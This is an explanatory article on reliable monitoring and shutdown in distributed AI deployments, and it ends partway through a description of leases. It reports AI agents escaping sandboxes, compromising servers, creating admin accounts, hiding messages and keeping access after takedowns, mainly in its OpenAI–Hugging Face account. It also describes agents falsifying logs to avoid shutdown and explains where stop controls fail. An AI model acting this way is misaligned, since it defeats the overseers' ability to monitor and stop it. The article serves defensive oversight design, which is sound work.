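# Keeping monitoring and shutdown signals reliable in distributed AI systems

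## Distributed AI deployments and the signals that oversee them

A distributed AI deployment is an AI system that runs on many machines at once, usually in more than one data centre. Examples include a chatbot with millions of users and a fleet of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running code and calling other software. The people who oversee such a system usually work remotely, reading monitoring data from the machines and sending back orders to pause, stop or resume. Without the monitoring data they cannot see what the system is doing, and they cannot stop it if their orders don't reach the machines.

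A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many of them, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI contrasts this with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that the data centres are in different parts of the world and have backup systems to carry work through an outage. Cutting grid power may not stop them either, since *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running with on-site backup power. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today that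 if a model is shut off, the software around it can switch to another company's model.

Shutdown is harder at larger scales. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, just unplugging a cable, and that a global one is almost impossible. Most commercial deployments lie somewhere between. The operator knows which machines it uses and has the right to stop them, but there may be thousands, in several buildings, and they receive commands over a network. Better signals on that network cannot stop copies running on somebody else's machines. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) states that shutdown when testing agents is similarly limited to what the evaluator still controls.

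### The parts of a deployment

The model runs on model servers, machines with specialised chips that compute its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers them through its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. A single copy of a model spans tens of chips or more, so the model is a distributed system even before anyone builds an agent on it.

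An agent needs additional parts, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* names those in the company's hosted agent service. The harness is a loop that calls the model and passes the model's requests to other software. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the model can run code and edit files. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the harness can add to it but cannot erase anything from it. A vault stores credentials (the keys and tokens that give access to outside services), and a proxy, or tool gateway, uses them on the agent's behalf.

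Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a bug and report it in a company's ticket system. The harness sends the request to a model server, which returns a command to run tests. The harness passes the command to a sandbox, perhaps in another building, and writes the result to the log. When the report is ready, the request to file it goes to the gateway, which fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call. The agent may also start sub-agents for parts of the job, each with its own loop.

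Separate software decides where the work runs and restarts it when it fails. Many companies use Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs on clusters of machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes worker machines that run the programs and a separate control plane that manages them. The control plane stores a record of what should be running, accepts instructions through a front end called the API server, assigns new work to machines through a scheduler, and starts replacements when fewer copies are running than the operator asked for. On each machine, a small program called the kubelet keeps the assigned work running.

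This division affects how a program can be stopped. If an engineer kills one copy by hand, the control plane may start another because the record still specifies it. The kubelet manages only what Kubernetes created, so it may be unable to stop a process that an agent launched some other way.

A cluster's control plane, which manages it, and its data plane, which does the work, can fail separately. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on 11 December 2024. The company, which operates hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, rolled out a new service to collect monitoring data. The service's configuration made every node run resource-intensive requests against the API servers, and the load took down the control plane in most of the large clusters. Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16 pm, four minutes after deployment, but they could not remove the service because doing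 so required the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. OpenAI promised several remedies, including emergency access to the API servers.

### Monitoring data up, orders down

*Software-Defined Agentic Serving* (2026) proposes a design for agent systems that separates monitoring from control. A metrics plane gathers telemetry, such as load and performance. A central controller reads all of it and adjusts the agents and tools through control settings that each agent exposes when it registers. The design is meant to improve speed and efficiency, but oversight needs the same two channels. One practical difficulty is that every agent and tool has its own interface, so someone must build each connection, and the controller cannot adjust a tool that lacks one.

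A stop order ends an agent's work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as a suspension at the agent's current checkpoint until a stated condition holds, with an optional time limit. The agent resumes from that checkpoint when the condition is met or the time runs out. A pause with a time limit therefore ends automatically if nobody acts, which makes it a poor substitute for a stop.

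Overseers want five properties from these messages.

1. Delivery: the message arrives although some machine or link on the way has failed. OpenAI's engineers in December 2024 had the right order and no way to deliver it.
2. Authenticity: the receiver can tell that the message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has changed it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with cyber agencies of four other countries, warns that attackers could alter, replay or spoof messages between the parts of an agent system. It asks for cryptographic signatures on commands.
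3. Timeliness: the message arrives soon enough to matter, and the receiver does not mistake an old one for a new one. The scale here is minutes. Under the procedure that OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, responders to a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios.
4. Coverage: the order reaches every target, sub-agents included. That presupposes a list of targets, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of agents that operators regularly compare with the agents actually running.
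5. Confirmation: the overseers learn what the order did. An acknowledgement proves at most that the order arrived. Whether the work ceased is a separate fact and needs separate evidence.

The same properties apply to the monitoring data, with small changes. A report that is late, forged or omits a tenth of the machines misleads its readers.

### An example with 1,000 workers

A hypothetical company helps illustrate these properties. It runs AI agents on 1,000 workers, which are servers that run the model or carry out an agent's actions. Data centre A holds 400 workers, and B and C hold 300 each. Five controllers, one in each data centre and two at other sites, have the right to order workers to pause, stop or resume. A controller may be a machine or a person with a key.

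Three routes lead to every worker: the cluster's ordinary control plane, a separate management network, and a line from an outside carrier. Each route enters each of the three data centres through its own relay, making nine relays in all. A relay is a node (any machine or process in the deployment) that passes messages on but is not authorised to issue them. The control channel consists of these routes and the software that carries orders to the workers and acknowledgements back.

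The company in the example should expect about one to four failures a day. This is a rough estimate because the published figures come mostly from training runs, which push hardware harder than some other uses do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which is 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which deals with machines that serve models to users, quotes IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month. If that rate applies per server, it comes to 0.7 to 1.7 failures a day per 1,000 servers.

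### Crashes, partitions and Byzantine faults

A crash fault is a failure in which a node stops responding, as when a GPU fails and its worker drops out in the middle of an agent's task. Crashes are the easiest fault to plan for, but they still make it impractical to confirm a shutdown by waiting for every worker to acknowledge it. Suppose a deployment of 1,000 workers has 2.3 independent failures a day, and each repair takes a day. On average 2.3 workers are then down at any moment, and the chance that all 1,000 are up is e<sup>−2.3</sup>, or about 10%. A controller that sends a stop signal and waits for 1,000 acknowledgements will therefore find at least one missing about nine times in ten. If repairs take an hour, the chance that all are up rises to 91%, but at least one acknowledgement will still be missing about 9% of the time, which is too often to treat every missing acknowledgement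 as an alarm.

A crash may not end the task, either. In Anthropic's agent service, a harness that crashes can restart on a new machine, read the session log and continue from the last event. Users want this, and it means the work can continue after the original machine has stopped.

A partition is a network failure that splits the nodes into groups unable to reach one another. Suppose a fault cuts every line into data centre C, separating the 300 workers and one controller inside it from the 700 workers and four controllers elsewhere. Nothing has crashed, and the agents in C keep working with their model, their sandboxes and whatever credentials are stored in the building. But from outside, C looks the same as if all 300 workers had died. Anthropic met the same ambiguity on a small scale in an early design, where a software bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked alike to the engineers.

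In a large cluster, link failures are frequent. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each link between a server's network card and its switch lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in under half an hour (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). At the same failure rate, if each of the 1,000 workers had one link for each of its three routes, one of the 3,000 links would fail about every 15 hours. A worker that loses one link can still be reached while the other two routes work. Links can also slow down without failing. The same paper cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, and an order that crosses such a link may arrive late.

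The third kind is the Byzantine fault, in which a node may do anything, including send false messages or send different messages to different nodes. A worker with a Byzantine fault might acknowledge a stop order to one controller, report to another that it never received the order, and keep running its agent.

Even when nobody intends harm, faulty chips sometimes compute wrong results without any error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six job interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. In the 32,000-GPU job above, numerical errors and silent corruption together made up 5.5% of interruptions. At that rate, the company in the example would have one such interruption about every eight days, counting only errors that someone noticed.

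Software can produce the same kind of fault. In August 2025 some of Anthropic's servers ran normally but gave bad answers, in a few cases with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply. A separate routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August and 16% in its worst hour, on 31 August. All of these servers would have passed a check that tests only whether a server is up, and the company's evaluations also missed the decline. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after weeks of user complaints.

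### Compromised workers, relays and controllers

A node is compromised when an intruder or the AI system itself, rather than the node's operator, controls what it does. The harm this causes depends on the node's role.

A compromised worker can ignore orders and send false reports about itself. It can also misuse any credentials it can access, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a compromised agent may do so while appearing to function normally. But it isn't authorized to give orders to the other 999 workers, and if those workers check where an order comes from, they will reject any it sends.

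If the relay that carries the management network into data centre A is compromised, it can drop, delay or repeat messages to and from 400 workers. If controllers sign their orders and workers sign their reports, the relay cannot forge either, and orders can still reach those workers over the other two routes.

Signatures don't protect against a compromised controller, because its orders are validly signed. If any single controller can stop the whole deployment, an intruder who takes over one of the five can cause a false stop (an unwarranted shutdown) of all 1,000 workers. If any single controller can also order a resumption, the intruder can cancel a stop that the other four ordered.

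### When the workload is the misbehaving party

Any large computer network has crashes, partitions and intruders. In an AI deployment, the program that the operators want to stop may itself be working against them. Unlike a jammed database, an AI agent can read a shutdown order and plan a response to it. It can also write and run code and start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Colgan and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which an agent feeds its owners falsified logs for weeks and their monitoring shows nothing wrong.

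Some proposed stop signals depend on the agent's cooperation, which operators cannot count on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a standard halt message that a server adds to the output an agent is already reading. A conforming agent stops and hands control back to its operator. The specification calls this a cooperative control and states that it is not a security control. That label seems right, because the message takes little effort to add and could keep a well-behaved agent from making a mistake, but it leaves the decision to stop with the agent.

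A stop that does not depend on the agent has to act at a point the agent does not control: the server's power supply, the network port, or the gateway that holds the credentials. In an early version of Anthropic's agent service, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, and an attacker who obtained them could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the agent weaker credentials but decided that this relied on a guess about what the model could not do with them, so it moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Anthropic made the change for security, but it also lets overseers close the gateway and cut the agent off from the services behind it, whether or not the agent complies. Closing the gateway does not stop computation in the sandbox, which has to be stopped separately.

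The logs need the same protection. *Safe AI Evaluation* says agents should not be able to modify the logs or the shutdown controls, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. So when one of the 1,000 workers reports "stopped", a controller has to check that report against something the worker does not run, such as the traffic a switch counts at the worker's network port.

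## What has to stop for a shutdown to be complete

A worker can correctly report "stopped" after ending the one process a controller named, even if a sub-agent in another building is still working on the same task. Nobody can confirm a shutdown until they have defined what it was meant to stop.

A shutdown is complete when nothing within the scope of the order is still computing or acting, and nothing left behind will restart what was stopped unless a controller orders a resumption. The scope may be one agent's task, every copy of a model, or the whole deployment. The definition covers restarting because much of the software in a deployment exists to bring back whatever stops. It doesn't require undoing the agent's past actions, because some, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and cleaning up is a separate job. The definition may come to matter in law. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop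 an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of a dangerous system.

Operators have quicker measures than a complete shutdown, but each leaves something running. Stopping a process ends only one program on one machine. Closing user access keeps customers from sending new requests, but agents that already have tasks can keep working, and so can the company's internal jobs. OpenAI's agents were working on an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, so taking ChatGPT offline would not have stopped them. Revoking an agent's credentials shuts it out of the services that accept them, but the agent keeps running and can still use any other credentials it holds.

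### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose an agent on a worker in data centre A is correcting 600 customer records. It has started four sub-agents, two in B and two in C. It has sent 220 corrections and queued another 40. At 14:00 an engineer kills the agent's harness.

The four sub-agents keep running because each has its own loop and calls the model itself. They are linked to the parent only if the programmers built a link. One way to do this is to give the whole job an identifier that every descendant inherits, so that a single shutdown command for that identifier reaches them all.

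Killing agents one by one from a list works less well, because the list goes out of date while the engineer works through it. Suppose 400 agents are running, the engineer kills them at a steady rate over five minutes, and each running agent starts a new sub-agent once every 50 minutes on average. An average of 200 listed agents are still running over those five minutes, which makes 1,000 agent-minutes, so they start about 20 sub-agents that are not on the list. The engineer can prevent this by blocking new starts before killing any agents.

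The 40 queued corrections sit in a separate service, which hands them to the next free worker. Many queues also take a job back if the worker that accepted it dies before reporting it done, so killing a worker can move its unfinished job to another one. Similarly, a timer set for 2 am will start its task even if the agent that scheduled it has been shut down. The engineer therefore has to freeze the queue and the timers as well.

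The 220 corrections have already changed the database, and one or two more may be crossing the network, where a stop order can't recall them either. The operator can check the gateway's log to see which requests went out and repair the damage by hand, though some of the damage may be on other companies' machines. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents that stored files and credentials in a stranger's account at an outside storage service, which the company then had to arrange to preserve and remove.

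A copied credential works for whoever holds it until it expires or its issuer revokes it, so a database token that an agent wrote to a shared file can still work after the agent is stopped. The problem is worse if the agent has obtained a key for issuing credentials, because it can then replace each one the operator revokes. OpenAI's agents had such a key by 13 July 2026. Six days later, in a separate test run, agents using a different model regained administrator access with what the earlier agents had left in shared storage, which killing the earlier agents would not have prevented.

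Other checkpoints of the model may also be running. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Laboratories save many checkpoints and often train further models from one. If a model is shut down because of something it has learned to do, stopping one checkpoint leaves the others able to do it. OpenAI also had a case of this, in which the agents that set up an unauthorised message board on 8 July ran a model that the company had trained while an earlier board was open.

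Automatic restarts can come from several layers at once. A supervisor program on the machine restarts a process that dies, the cluster's control plane replaces a missing copy, an autoscaler adds copies when a queue grows, and a training job reloads its last checkpoint. Before killing anything, the engineer has to change the record each layer works from, for instance by setting the desired number of copies to zero.

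A restart can also run software that the operator didn't install. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted program image in a shared store with their own. If a test container had restarted, it could have loaded and run the replacement automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any container did so.

### Fencing a node from outside

Killing a process or emptying a local queue requires the node to carry out an order. Fencing avoids this dependence by cutting off the node's power, network access or credentials from outside. In an AI deployment, the operator can also cut the link between the agent and the model server, which leaves the agent's harness running with no model to plan its next step.

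| Where to cut | How the cut works | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | The model server refuses the agent's requests | Scripts that the agent has already written; any model on the worker itself |
| Credentials | The gateway stops acting for the agent, and issuers revoke its tokens | Computation; use of credentials that the operator doesn't know about |
| Network | The switches disable every port that serves the worker | Computation on the worker |
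| Power | A switched outlet or a management chip turns the server off | Sub-agents and queued jobs on other machines; a restart when power returns |

Suppose worker 417 in data centre B has not obeyed a stop order. The operator can make the cuts in the table's order, from the easiest to reverse to the most drastic, checking after each. First the model servers refuse the worker's requests, and their logs show whether it keeps sending them. Next the gateway drops its credentials. The switches then disable its three ports, one for each of its routes in the example. The operator cuts power last because turning the server off destroys the data in its memory, which investigators may want. In an emergency the operator would make all four cuts at once and accept losing that data.

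Large servers usually have two power supplies, so cutting power to one requires both outlets to be off at the same time. Many operators turn servers off remotely through a management chip that draws its power from the server itself. If the server loses all power, the chip stops responding too, and the operator can't tell whether the server is off or the management link has failed. A switched outlet with its own network connection avoids this problem. Cutting grid power to the building is not enough, because its backup supplies keep the servers running.

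A shutdown program on the node can fail for the same reason as the node itself. If the machine hangs, the program hangs too. If the network splits, no shutdown order reaches it. If an intruder or an agent gains full control of the machine, they can kill or alter the program. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained that level of control over a server that had been hosting containers, and from then on nobody could rely on any safeguard running on it.

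Cluster engineers have used fencing for decades, mostly to protect data. Suppose two servers share a disk and one runs a database. If that server stops responding and the other starts the database too, both may write to the disk at once and corrupt the data. Pacemaker, an open-source cluster manager, therefore handles such failures in a fixed order.

1. The other nodes notice that the silent node's heartbeats have stopped. A heartbeat is a message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still running.
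2. They check that they form a majority, so that the two halves of a split cluster don't each try to fence the other.
3. They tell a fencing device, such as a switched outlet, to turn the silent node off.
4. They wait for the device to confirm that it has done so.
5. They start the database on another node.

If Pacemaker gets no confirmation, it tries again and leaves the database down in the meantime, because its designers preferred an outage to two copies running at once.

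Kubernetes is less strict by default. When a node becomes unreachable, Kubernetes waits about five minutes and then starts replacements for ordinary services on other nodes, even though the originals may still be running. The only exceptions are programs that must not run twice under one name, which it does not replace until the node returns or an administrator declares the node gone.

That default can enlarge a deployment just when its overseers want to shrink it. In the earlier example, a fault cuts every line into data centre C. If A and B have spare capacity, a control plane outside C starts replacements there for the agents on C's 300 workers, and two copies of each task may run for a while. A stop order then reaches the replacements in A and B but not the originals in C.

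Fencing C's workers is difficult for the same reason, since their switches and outlets are behind the failed lines. From outside, the operator can have the gateway and outside services refuse C's credentials, which will matter once the lines come back or if the agents have another way out. Stopping the computation requires either a person in the building or a permission to run that expires unless renewed, which the next section covers.

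The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends several of these cuts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will follow. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately, which may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC asks for controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model infrastructure.

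Two other recommendations make those cuts easier. The NCSC advises operators to run agents separately from the service that runs the model, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Without that separation, the operator has no link to cut and must take down the agent and the model together. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. An operator can then revoke one agent's access without disturbing the others, and a copy that the operator missed soon stops working when its credentials expire.

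### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how far detection can be from a complete shutdown. In summer 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with some production safeguards switched off, and they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied the sandboxes with software packages.

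The first chance to stop the agents came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. With hindsight, this was a missed stop, meaning a shutdown that was ordered or needed but did not take effect. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before the alert.

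The agents' activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found signs of the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought up a rebuilt server with the known holes closed, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The takedown on 5 July removed one server and one set of credentials. It left the model, the evaluation and the tasks that had led the agents to look for a way out, and all of these came back on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time how significant the communication between agents was. They treated the event as a server compromise, and their response was reasonable for that kind of event.

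Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, so stopping any single agent would have made little difference.

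Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

A monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. According to OpenAI's timeline, some of the most serious steps happened during that gap. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

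In the first hours of 20 July, the responders also terminated six pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. Accounts and repositories remain after the agent that created them is stopped.

Later that day OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running at all, which prevented new starts. It also temporarily denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment.

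Finding everything that ran the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the research model and models derived from it. The shutdown reported two days earlier was therefore probably incomplete, unless that report did not count some of the work. On 29 July staff found one more checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down. This was six days after the first report and nearly ten days after responders began stopping the evaluation.

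All three alerts came on a weekend, and the one on 19 July came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI does not blame the hour for any delay, but Turner reports that the NCSC's advice includes running early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to watch, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

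### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report announced a new rule that gives staff 30 minutes to investigate a severe alert before pausing the activity. Such alerts page staff at any hour. The report also announced two tools still in development. One would let staff find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type. The other would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time.

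The 30-minute rule would probably have made a large difference on 19 July. A pause by 12:33 would have come before all the later steps in OpenAI's timeline, which began at 14:43. The rule's effect on 27 June is less certain. Responders then had a true alert but judged that it didn't warrant a stop. The new rule no longer allows that choice for severe alerts, but someone has to class the alert as severe, and unusual network traffic during a hacking test might not have qualified.

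The next test of the arrangements came on 20 September, another Sunday. An agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection was far quicker than in July, but stopping the run took five times as long as the rule allows for a decision. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

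The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. On 9 November OpenAI announced a central stopping system. Its *Control Room* describes the system as connecting every research workload that uses inference and halting model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

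*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts the link between an agent and its model. A researcher's job first gets a unique ID from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its ID as terminated in Control Room, and the engines then refuse its requests.

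The check is in the inference engines. OpenAI told Raj's readers that research code is decentralised and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths. A researcher can forget to build a stop function into a new experiment, but the experiment still has to get its output from an engine. The same reasoning applies to other companies.

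The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. There are too many requests for the engines to check permission for each one, so the system stores permissions briefly, and a stored permission can outlast the stop order. OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay to zero. For most purposes, the 35 seconds matter little compared with the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, the alert came after 12 minutes. If the decision had then taken the full 30 minutes, a stop through Control Room would have come about 43 minutes after the first query. A monitor can also order the stop itself, which would save most of those 30 minutes.

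Revoking a research process's authorisation is still less than a complete shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the process may keep running without further output from the model. A script that the agent wrote earlier can go on copying files, and accounts that it created remain. The stop reaches sub-agents if they run under the same job ID, but it does not reach anything outside the system. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models started outside Control Room. The system covers only research. Raj writes that the company's customer-facing servers are more centralised and already have their own way to take a model down.

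If Control Room fails, the engines deny all requests until it returns. According to The Insider, this applied to frontier research at the time of the announcement and was due to extend to the rest within days. The 35 seconds are OpenAI's own claim. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how often the system stopped a job by mistake. The design is sound in that it doesn't depend on the workload, but September's failure also involved an automatic stop that OpenAI had expected to work.

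MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce, sells a similar tool called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it can halt a request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent can go on computing without its credentials, but for a business agent, cutting off access to other systems may be most of what matters.

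### Confirming that everything stopped

Suppose the controllers order all 1,000 workers in the example to stop, and 998 acknowledge. The missing acknowledgements don't show whether each of the other two workers crashed, lost its connection, stopped without its acknowledgement getting through, or ignored the order.

With an average of 2.3 workers down at any moment, crashes alone would produce about two missing acknowledgements, so an operator could easily dismiss them. Suppose that 0.23% of workers are down and another 0.01% are running but silent. Then each silent worker has about a 4% chance (0.01/0.24) of still running, and an operator who always attributed two silent workers to crashes would be wrong about 8% of the time. The 0.01% is an assumption, and it could be far too low if the agents are trying to avoid shutdown.

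Finding out what happened to the two workers may take hours, but the operator can confirm the shutdown without knowing. The operator can fence both workers, then use other equipment to check that their outlets are off and their switch ports are closed. Since the order was to stop everything, turning off a worker that had already crashed does almost no harm.

The 998 acknowledgements also need checking, because a compromised worker can send a false one. Evidence from outside the worker includes the power it draws, the traffic at its network ports, and the requests that model servers receive from it. None of these is sufficient alone. An idle server still draws power, and a small job may hardly change the reading. A worker can compute without sending anything, and one that runs the model locally makes no requests to a model server. A worker that shows no sign of activity on any of the three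 is much more likely to have stopped.

Operators should run these checks on every worker, because a single machine can make a shutdown fail. Sampling works well for estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss one machine. If one of the 998 workers is still running and an engineer inspects 50 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%.

All of this assumes that 1,000 is the right total. If the list omits three workers, the controllers can receive every expected acknowledgement and pass every check while three machines keep running. OpenAI's extra checkpoint was apparently this kind of omission. It had little traffic, which may be why nobody found it sooner. The inventory for a complete shutdown has to include the machines, the agents and their sub-agents, the checkpoints and where each is loaded, the queues and timers, the credentials issued, and the software that restarts things.

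An operator can test an inventory by compiling it twice from unrelated records and comparing the results. Suppose the scheduler's records list 980 running agents, the model servers' logs list 950, and 931 appear in both. Together the two lists contain 999 different agents. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 980 × 950 ÷ 931 = 1,000, so about one agent is probably missing from both lists.

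The method assumes that an agent missing from one record is no more likely than other agents to be missing from the other. An agent that somebody started outside the scheduler, with a model running on its own worker, would break that assumption because it would appear in neither record. The estimate would then be too low, and the operator would need a third record that such an agent can't easily avoid, such as power use or the cloud provider's bill.

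## Stop commands and permissions that expire

A worker can run until a controller tells it to stop, or it can run only while a controller keeps renewing its permission. The two designs behave differently only when the network fails to deliver messages.

Suppose a fault cuts every line into data centre C at 14:00, the controllers outside decide at 14:05 to stop the whole deployment, and engineers repair the lines at 20:00. If C's 300 workers run until they receive a stop command, they keep running for almost six hours after the decision, or about 1,775 worker-hours in total. If they instead need permission that expires after 60 seconds, they all stop by about 14:01, four minutes before the decision. If the controllers never decide to stop the deployment, the expiring permission causes 300 false stops, while the stop-command design does no harm.

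A lease is permission to run that expires at a set time unless renewed. In the example, the service that renews the leases has to be outside C, because otherwise the controller inside C could keep all 300 workers running.

### The two generals problem

Acknowledgements and repeated sending make a stop command more reliable, but not certain. The classic demonstration is the two generals problem, which Eralp Akkoyunlu and two colleagues posed in 1975. In the version in *Two Generals and Time Machines*, an enemy army led by General Eve lies between General Alice and General Bob. Alice and Bob will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by letters, which Eve's soldiers may intercept.

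Alice writes to Bob that she will attack at dawn. She doesn't know whether the letter arrived, so she waits for his reply before committing her army. Bob doesn't know whether his reply arrived, so he waits for Alice to confirm it, and her confirmation may get lost too. A short argument shows that exchanging more messages wouldn't help.

1. Suppose some exchange of letters guarantees that the generals act together whichever letters go missing, and that they attack if all the letters arrive. Take the shortest exchange that works.
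2. Whoever sends the last letter hears nothing afterwards and cannot tell whether it arrived. That general must therefore attack either way.
3. The other general must then attack even if the last letter goes missing, because otherwise one army would attack alone.
4. The last letter therefore makes no difference, and the generals could leave it out. That gives a shorter exchange that works, which contradicts step 1.

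Sending no letters cannot work either, because Bob would never learn of the plan. The Paper Trail's *Consensus with lossy links* (2009) points out that the result holds even in an otherwise synchronous network, where every message that arrives does so within a known time. Faster links don't remove the problem if they can still lose messages.

Stopping a worker is easier than coordinating an attack, because the worker can stop without knowing whether the controller received its acknowledgement. A single genuine acknowledgement confirms that the order arrived, but nothing guarantees that both messages will get through. Repeating the order helps against random losses. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a million. During a network partition, no copy gets through, however many the controller sends.

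A lease avoids the need to deliver a stop order. Suppose Bob has agreed to withdraw at dusk unless a letter from Alice asks him to stay another day. If Alice wants him to withdraw, she writes nothing, so Eve has no letter to intercept. By nightfall Alice can be sure that Bob has gone, provided that he keeps his word and can tell the time, and that Eve cannot forge letters. The theorem still holds, but the uncertainty is now about whether Bob will stay, because Eve may intercept the letter asking him to.

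### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for file caching. At Stanford, workstations kept local copies of files from a shared server, and the server had to avoid changing a file while a workstation was still relying on the old version. Each copy came with a lease that expired after, say, ten seconds. To change a file, the server asked every leaseholder for approval. If one didn't answer, the server waited for its lease to run out, so a dead workstation or a broken cable could delay the change by only a few seconds.

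Earlier file systems had tried both extremes. In a prototype of the Andrew file system, workstations checked with the server each time they opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server as the system grew. A later version had the server notify workstations when a file changed. A workstation that missed a notice could keep using an old copy until it next contacted the server, which it did at least every ten minutes. Asking permission before every action corresponds to a lease of zero length, and a stop command corresponds to a lease of unlimited length.

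In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of an unshared file, a ten-second lease reduced checking traffic to 10% of what a zero-length lease would cause. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than it would be with an unlimited lease.

For a worker in an AI deployment, a 60-second lease could work as follows.

1. The worker reads its own clock, say 14:00:00, and sends a renewal request containing a new random number.
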